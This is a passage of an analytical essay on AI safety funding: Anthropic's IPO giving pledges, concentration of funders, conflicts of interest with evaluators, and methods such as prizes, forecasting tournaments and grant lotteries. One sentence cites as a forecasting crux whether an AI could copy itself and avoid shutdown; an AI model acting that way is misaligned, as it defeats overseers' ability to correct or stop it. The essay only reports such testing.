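| Anthropic's match for those shares | $49bn | Anthropic has to add its own shares to the employees' gifts |
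| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118bn | The founders have to keep a promise that doesn't legally bind them |

These sums come to about $263bn, or roughly 18% of the company's shares in June. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20%. About half of the staff take part in the matching programme. Longer-serving employees get three matching shares for each one they pledge, and newer employees get one. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost.

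Very little of this is cash yet. According to Anthropic (2026), existing shareholders sold only 23.6m shares in the offering, worth about $2bn. Staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, as Dina reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of theirs. Even then, donors can move shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

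Anthropic has already made some smaller gifts. It gave $40m this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is about twice what the former advocacy employee guessed the whole field spends on direct advocacy in a year, although it is corporate political spending, not philanthropy. Anthropic has also promised $50m to charities in the San Francisco area and has paid out the first $500,000. It has promised larger sums for work on AI and jobs.

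The OpenAI Foundation is further along, but it has still paid out less than a thousandth of the value of its stake in OpenAI. It owns about a quarter of the company, worth roughly $220bn at the spring 2026 valuation. By late September it had announced $815m in commitments across all its causes, approved agreements for more than $750m and paid out nearly $200m, according to figures that Manifund cites. Its goal of $1bn in a year is for agreements, not payments.

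Nobody knows how much of the new money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a rough estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37bn a year to intended giving. Five per cent of that would match everything Manifund expects AI safety funds to give in 2026. But charities working on global poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share, and at least one founder plans to give to a US savings programme for children. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company does most of the work towards its mission, including safety research, internally. It gives help for workers as an example of what the Public Benefit Fund might support.

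### Thousands of donors or a few advisers

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them take part in the matching programme, their pledges and the match together average about $26m per participant. Someone who gave that amount over ten years would give more each year than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025. Early employees presumably hold much more than recent ones, but hundreds of people could still each afford to run a small fund.

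Independent donors could support work that existing funders avoid. Good Ventures has stopped funding some subjects, such as whether AI systems could be sentient, and its legal status limits how it can support lobbying groups. Individuals can spend their own money on lobbying, but Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

How much the new donors diversify funding depends on who makes their decisions. Suppose they give AI safety $1.85bn a year, doubling the expected total for 2026, while the existing funds' budgets stay the same. The effective number of funders is now 3.0 by the concentration index from earlier.

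| Who decides how to spend the new money | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Thousands of donors, each deciding alone | 12 |
| One new adviser | 3.0 |
| Coefficient Giving | 1.7 |

Twelve effective funders would be a great improvement, but only if the donors think independently. If all funders' errors correlate at 0.3, twelve are equivalent to about 2.8 independent judgments, compared with 1.9 today, so most of the possible gain disappears.

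Many employees will want advice because choosing grants takes a lot of time and they already have jobs. Coefficient appointed a head of philanthropic advice in October to oversee the expansion of its service for major donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told an audience in July that there was plenty of room for others and that he didn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. If he is right, donors may rely on several large advisers rather than one, but that would still produce far fewer separate judgments than thousands of donors choosing for themselves.

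### How donors could shape their own oversight

A forum essay of March 2026 argues that the new money could weaken the organisations meant to oversee AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, summarises the argument. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, and some went to work for AI companies and became rich as the companies rose in value. Their donations will now go through effective altruism's advisers and funds to AI safety nonprofits, including some that evaluate the donors' employers.

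The essay predicts that these donors will prefer certain kinds of work. Someone who works at Anthropic may fund tests that feed into the company's safety policy, or research that makes its models more reliable. The same person is less likely to fund a campaign to shut the company down. If enough donors choose this way, groups that criticize the companies will grow more slowly than others, even if no one tries to silence them.

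The essay borrows the image of Moloch, which some bloggers use for outcomes that competition produces even though nobody wants them, but concedes that regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, is often a better description. It draws a comparison with a drug company that pays for the institute testing its drugs. Even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, the institute may become less able to report that a drug has failed.

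The argument is weakest where it moves from individual preferences to capture. Anthropic's employees may believe in different things and fund them accordingly. Some may dislike the company's policies or give to groups that want a pause. One reader suggested a stronger reason to expect agreement, that people who think nobody should build frontier AI don't usually take jobs building it. The donors would then agree, before any colleague had influenced them, on one of the field's main cruxes, which is whether a safety-minded company should build the most capable models. Thousands of separate donors could therefore make the same mistake on that question.

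The author predicted that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares would exceed 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. The author also predicted that organisations recommending binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the field. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. The author would concede being wrong if more than half of the field's money came from outside the industry and safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

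The 40% prediction could easily come true without any capture. If other funders kept giving $1.85bn a year, Anthropic money would pass 40% of the total at about $1.2bn a year, less than 0.5% of the $263bn. Funding could also be diverse even if the Anthropic share were large. If Anthropic money made up 45% of the total and money from outside the industry 52%, that would match the author's warning but also meet half of the author's condition for being wrong.

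The growth of groups that want binding limits would be more informative. For a fair test, researchers would need to compare these groups with others of similar size and quality that don't want such limits, as in the dispute over the Center for AI Policy. They would also need to trace the source of each donation, because a grant from a donor-advised fund or an adviser could hide the connection to Anthropic.

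The essay also lists reasons it could be wrong. Governments in Britain, the United States and the European Union are spending more on AI safety and enforcement, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund AI safety or governance. These sources are promising but still small compared with what Anthropic's donors might give, and they aren't always independent of existing funders. The US National Science Foundation's $10.9m AI safety programme, for example, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The author also didn't know what conflict-of-interest rules the main funders already had, and acknowledged that good ones could prevent much of the harm.

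### When an investor pays the evaluator

Some of these conflicts already exist. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how well they manage risks, consistently ranks Anthropic first. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on its projects, including its method for rating companies.

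That ranking could be fair. SaferAI publishes its criteria, and it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. An organisation with no money from AI investors could apply the same criteria to the same companies. If Anthropic still came first by a similar margin, the funding would be a less plausible explanation for its rank. But this test wouldn't reveal a bias in the choice of criteria, so the second organisation should also write its own.

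Coefficient's connection to Anthropic is partly personal. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had directly influenced Coefficient's grants. Two of Anthropic's founders were among Karnofsky's early advisers on AI, so a donor looking for views different from Coefficient's original ones may not find them among Anthropic's leaders.

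Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible for AI safety grants at the OpenAI Foundation. Those grants may be excellent, but an organisation that publishes a damaging assessment of OpenAI would have good reason to wonder whether doing so will hurt its next proposal to his team.

Giving their shares away wouldn't separate Anthropic's founders from the company either. Through a special share, the founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Each founder can give away 98% of their stake and keep a say in those votes. A separate trust, however, can appoint most of the board. Founders who gave away that much would no longer profit much from a favourable evaluation of Anthropic, but would still be responsible for the company.

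METR tries to avoid financial conflicts by raising money from a wider group of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But it still depends on AI companies for permission to test their models before release, which no law requires them to give. Even an evaluator with independent income may still worry that it will lose access if its findings are harsh.

### Who depends on AI shares?

A grantee can lose its funding if a donor's wealth disappears, even if that donor never influenced its work. Several of the field's largest funders have connections to the same few companies. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Macroscopic) all invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

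| Funder | Share of expected 2026 giving | Connection to shares in Anthropic or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 54.0% | Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic; he and Cari Tuna have moved the stake to a nonprofit |
| OpenAI Foundation | 13.5% | Owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 10.8% | Its donors' holdings aren't public |
| Macroscopic | 5.4% | Invested in Anthropic in 2021; its present stake isn't public |
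| Astralis Foundation | 5.4% | Its donors' holdings aren't public |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 3.5% | Tallinn and Moskovitz pay for its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 2.4% | Tallinn and Moskovitz are among its donors |
| AISTOF | 2.2% | Its donors' holdings aren't public |
| Schmidt Sciences | 1.1% | Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021; his present stake isn't public |

The six funders with a known connection expect to give about 80% of the 2026 total. A crash would not necessarily eliminate all of that money, because someone who invested in 2021 may have since sold, and most of these donors have other assets. But some of those assets are also exposed to AI. Moskovitz made his fortune from Meta, which has spent heavily on AI, and Schmidt made his from Google, which owns about 14% of Anthropic.

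AI companies' shares were volatile in the autumn of 2026. Pollard reports that high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia have left sceptics doubting how much money there will be to give away. TechCrunch valued Anthropic's charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, at $156bn when a share cost about $95. Two trading days later they were worth $144bn. That $12bn fall is more than the roughly $8bn that Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014.

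Anthropic's shares didn't always follow the market, though. They closed 17% above the offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). On 23 November the Nasdaq rose by about 6% and Anthropic fell by 1.4%. Three days of trading are too few to tell how closely the company's price will track those of other AI companies. Bad news about one company might help its rivals, but a general loss of confidence in AI would probably hurt them all.

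Several budgets could shrink together if AI shares fell. Suppose AI shares halve, other assets keep their value, and each donor's giving changes in proportion to their wealth. The budgets and exposures below are invented.

| Donors | Yearly budget before | Share of wealth in AI companies | Yearly budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest present funder | $1,000m | 30% | $850m |
| An AI company's foundation | $250m | 100% | $125m |
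| Other present funders | $600m | 20% | $540m |
| New donors from AI companies | $1,000m | 100% | $500m |
| Total | $2,850m | | $2,015m |

The total falls by 29%. Without the new donors it would have fallen by 18%, from $1,850m to $1,515m. The new money makes the field's income less stable, but even after the crash the field has more than it would have had in a good year without it. The danger is that organisations hire as if the $2,850m will last, and then have to cut $835m when every funder they might turn to is also cutting.

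Foundations that spend slowly can keep up their grants when their assets lose value, as Open Philanthropy did when it raised its giving in 2022 despite large losses. Donors who want to give quickly, because they expect AI to transform the world soon, will have less in reserve for a bad year. They can protect their grantees by selling shares once they are allowed to and setting aside the cash for several years of grants.

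### What safeguards can do

On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced a policy for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets, rather than stay with Coefficient or Good Ventures. This is meant to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy from depending on the companies' profits. The charity says Coefficient expects to have donated shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

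This removes an obvious motive for favouring those companies, but it is a default, so Coefficient can make exceptions. Coefficient also supports mosquito nets, so it would presumably be glad if a company it had backed made the charity richer. The charity takes on the risk that the shares will fall. If they did, it might ask Coefficient for more money just when AI safety groups were doing the same.

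A spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had transferred their older stake in Anthropic in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit. The couple haven't named the nonprofit that received it. If that nonprofit funds AI safety, its grantees may still depend on Anthropic's share price, and outsiders will find it hard to check for conflicts of interest until they know its name.

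Some organisations could refuse money from AI companies and their staff, as Astralis does. This gives outsiders a simple reason to trust an evaluator's findings. But if every safety group did the same, the field would lose its best chance to depend less on its main funder, so the rule makes most sense for groups that judge particular companies. Others could limit the combined amount they take from donors whose wealth comes from the same company, since a limit of 20% per donor would still let five donors with Anthropic shares provide all of a group's funding.

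Savings protect an organisation when its income falls, whatever its donors own. Redwood Research reported about $10m in revenue in 2023 but only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9m. It could keep paying its researchers because it had money in reserve.

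## Can judgments be made more independent without new funders?

New funders take years to establish, and they may hire the old funders' advisers. An existing funder can start addressing its own errors sooner by offering prizes to people who change its mind, paying believers and sceptics to argue, asking people which of their beliefs they worked out for themselves, or giving away some of its money by lottery.

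### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

On 23 September 2022, seven weeks before its team resigned, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5m to anyone who could change its views about AI. The Fund's Nick Beckstead wrote that its concern with AI might be a misguided sideshow, and that learning this quickly could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The contest counted AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it transformed the world about as much as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour would. Beckstead published his own probability for each of three claims, along with the prize for changing it.

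| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5m for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control ruins humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Arguments must cut someone's odds by a factor of 2.3 to move them from 15% to 7%, or raise the odds by a factor of about three to move them from 15% to 35%. Shifts of that size do happen. In an update the same year, Cotra tripled her odds of transformative AI by 2036.

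Beckstead explained the probabilities mainly by citing Open Philanthropy's reports, including Cotra's. The field's two largest funders had different donors and staff, but they drew on the same reports for the field's central questions, so a successful contest might have corrected the views of both.

Entrants had reason to doubt that the contest would succeed. The fund conceded in its announcement that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk might be unwilling to admit a mistake. It therefore set up a separate panel of superforecasters, who could award $200,000 or more to an entrant whom the fund had wrongly passed over for a large prize. But the fund didn't promise to read every entry, and planned to rely partly on people it trusted to point out the good ones. One reader warned that this would miss unknown authors, saying that about half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy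 contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum and had won only because the judges read every entry.

Another reader asked why existing criticism hadn't already changed the fund's mind. Five people had reviewed an Open Philanthropy report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. The two who found little to disagree with were a forecaster and a researcher at the Future Fund. The other three were academic economists, and two of them thought such growth very unlikely. Others replied that the economists had also praised the report and offered intuitions more than counterarguments. Even so, an outsider deciding whether to spend three months on an essay would want to know what had been wrong with the earlier criticism.

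The contest was never tested. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy announced a replacement within two weeks, and Schukraft (2022) promised in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that work posted since 23 September would be eligible.

The replacement contest offered a total of $225,000 for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 and the risk of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Open Philanthropy's own employees were the judges, and it kept their names secret so that entrants could not write for one person's beliefs. The judges' probabilities already ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. Their range for AGI by 2043 matched the two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000, so people at Open Philanthropy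 already held both of those opinions.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 entries and six winners. One of the two $50,000 top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. The other went to an essay arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its good behaviour. Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) $75,000 for a forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

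The judges were therefore willing to reward people who thought them too worried. When asked whether the judges had changed their minds, an organiser at Open Philanthropy said the winning entries hadn't collectively moved their views "a ton", and added that its employees didn't hold a single view to begin with. Yet two-thirds of an essay's score was supposed to depend on how far it changed a judge's beliefs. The best arguments may have been weak, or the judges hard to move. Each judge's probabilities before and after reading, and ratings of the same essays by judges from another field, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Open Philanthropy announced only the winners. Several readers asked which arguments had persuaded anyone, and one expected that nobody would know what to do with the result.

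### Setting believers against sceptics

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that won the $75,000, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and similar subjects. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with people of their own type, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. They had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people more accurate.

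The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. They also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, as might be expected if they talk mostly to people who agree with them.

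In a smaller project in April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for the reasons people disagree about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, they recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The two groups read, argued online and met by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

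| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has some very bad outcome within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

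The gap on the main question shrank by about a fifth, but not all of that change came from argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the rest, since each group could summarise the other's case well. They also mostly agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The concerned participants trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, and started from the fact that cleverer species have often wiped out less clever ones. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

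The project also searched for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. The researchers think this is mostly because trusted peers would have had a good reason. Even so, people in each group may be waiting for one another to change their minds first.

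This project is the closest so far to the test proposed earlier, in which outsiders study the field's arguments, and the outsiders were not persuaded. But the researchers had picked people who already disagreed strongly, so we can't tell what someone with no settled opinion would have concluded. The concerned participants also came through the network whose independence is in question. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and the effective altruism community suggested those participants.

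### How the forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. On that result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should have become about 79% confident in the experts' picture of AI progress.

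Both groups had underestimated AI, though, and the outsiders had underestimated it by more. Bringing in people with different sources would have made these forecasts worse, as well as those for the cost of training runs. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the existing trend. Accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use these scores to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

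Events have since brought the groups closer on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster on a newer panel each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If so, the experts expected it by 2050 and the superforecasters by 2047. Over nine months, the gap between the groups' forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040 fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. That fits the sceptics' earlier statement that demonstrations would persuade them when theory didn't.

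Forecasters who agree about dates still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The panel's experts give a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The concerned group of 2023 gave a 20% chance of a worse outcome.

Funders can now get a further opinion cheaply from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. In September that median was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2050, compared with 2% from the experts. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July. But all four came from OpenAI or Anthropic and were presumably trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, so a funder shouldn't count them as four independent judges.

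### Saying where a belief came from

People can also make their existing judgments more useful by saying how they reached them. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests some wording. One person might say they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model, got 2030, and haven't checked its assumptions. Another might say they simply defer to Cotra, and a third that they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

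Reporting an independent impression separately from an overall view can keep others from counting the same evidence more than once. For example, three researchers start with even odds on whether AI companies will keep cooperating, and each finds separate evidence that justifies 60% confidence, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If they pool their evidence, the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and all three should be 77% confident. A newcomer who hears "77%" from each of them and treats the answers as independent would multiply the odds again, get 38 to 1, and end up 97% confident on the same evidence. If each researcher had said "60% on my own, 77% after talking to the others", the newcomer would have combined the three 60% estimates and reached 77%.

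The habit depends on people knowing when they are deferring. One commenter pointed out that someone who hears a technical reason for short timelines may think they are weighing the reason when they are trusting the speaker, who may not have mentioned the counterarguments. Another found that the two numbers became harder to keep separate over time. An impression also counts as independent even if it comes from reading the same three essays as everyone else. Separate reporting stops people from counting one opinion several times, but it can't reveal errors in the essays they all read.

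Collecting judgments before discussion avoids some of this, because people haven't yet adjusted to one another the way the Zurich students did. FRI's tournament collected individual forecasts first, so we know how little the discussion changed them. Nobody seems to have measured whether either practice has spread in AI safety or improved a decision there.

### Checking the evidence that people share

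Somebody has to check the shared evidence itself, in case it is wrong. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research claims, with stricter requirements for claims that would justify releasing a system. Researchers would register their plans in advance, report failures, keep a list of what they don't know, and have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim.

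Navaie's early evidence suggests that such tests are rare. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie coded these papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie says independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the averages Navaie reports range from 0 for safety testing to 1 for interpretability. Full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty scored zero in every group. A second reader scored only three of the eight papers and mostly agreed with the original scores.

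The most useful suggestion for funders is to set aside 5% to 10% of safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent results. That would be about $8m to $16m a year if applied to the $157m that Coefficient put into technical safety grants in 2025. A researcher who found a flaw in a popular programme could then apply for this money. But the same funder would still choose the teams, and might not think to test the claims it found most obvious.

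A laboratory that adopted the code alone would be at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't, so Navaie wants conferences, funders or regulators to require it. Nobody has tested whether papers that follow the code are right more often. The code covers research findings, but many of the field's cruxes are forecasts that no team can replicate. It might still have helped with Cotra's forecast, since a team paid to attack the forecast could have checked its figure for algorithmic progress against tasks other than image classification.

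### Giving some of the money by lottery

Navaie would randomly select which major claims get an independent check, so that laboratories couldn't steer the checkers away from weak claims. A funder could also select projects at random, an approach the philosopher Shahar Avin modelled in *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019).

In Avin's model, possible research projects are points on a landscape, and a point's height is how much a project there would add to knowledge. Researchers explore nearby points and move uphill, and a central funder decides who gets to work. Peer reviewers can judge only proposals close to points that someone has already explored, so they keep sending researchers to familiar areas, while a lottery sends some of them elsewhere. In the simulations, funding that included random choice did significantly better than peer review on large landscapes, where many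 of the best points were still unseen, but it had no such advantage on small ones.

Awarding some grants at random could reduce the effect of an assumption that reviewers share. Suppose a funder has 100 sound proposals and money for 40, and its reviewers all wrongly dismiss the same 20. If the reviewers choose all 40 grants, none of those 20 gets money. If they choose 30 and the funder draws the other ten at random from the remaining 70 proposals, an average of about three of the 20 would get grants, and the chance that none gets one is under 3%. However, the ten random grants would go to proposals the reviewers rated lower, and some of those ratings will have been correct.

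In Avin's model, the worst a project can do is waste money. AI safety projects can also do harm, so a funder would need to remove dangerous proposals before the lottery. That screening could reintroduce the shared assumption. If the reviewers think public campaigns always backfire, they will exclude campaigns from the lottery as harmful.

Several science funders already use partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. A panel checks that each proposal is workable and could be transformative, and the council draws lots among those that pass. In a survey of applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63% of the 126 respondents accepted a lottery for these grants, but only 40% accepted one for other kinds. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't separate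 proposals of similar quality, and the British Academy began a trial with its small grants in 2022. These schemes are good evidence that a lottery is practical, but much weaker evidence that it produces better research.

A lottery would also give a funder a cleaner test of its own influence than comparing applicants who scored just above and just below a threshold, because the winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by chance.

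### Which shared errors each method can reach

| Method | What it can make less correlated | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | Assumptions, if the judges change their minds | The judges' shared sense of a good argument |
| Structured disagreement | Assumptions and one-sided reading | Differences in worldview that arguments don't reach |
| Reporting habits | Opinions that people copied from one another | Errors in evidence that everyone has read |
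| Independent checks of research | Errors in shared findings | Forecasts and value judgments |
| Partial lotteries | The choice of projects | Everyone's beliefs, and any bias in the screening |

The earlier example of three funders suggested that shared assumptions do the most damage. Prizes and structured disagreement target those assumptions directly, but both have been better at finding disagreement than at changing minds. Finding disagreement is still somewhat useful, because a funder can hedge between two views without deciding which is right. A lottery requires even less of the funder, since it can fund a project that reviewers wrongly dismissed even if they never discover their mistake.

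None of these measures gives a critic a secure income. A $50,000 prize might support a researcher for six months, and the winner of a grant lottery has to enter again when the money runs out. Someone whose work depends on the main funder being mistaken would still need another source of money to stay in the field.
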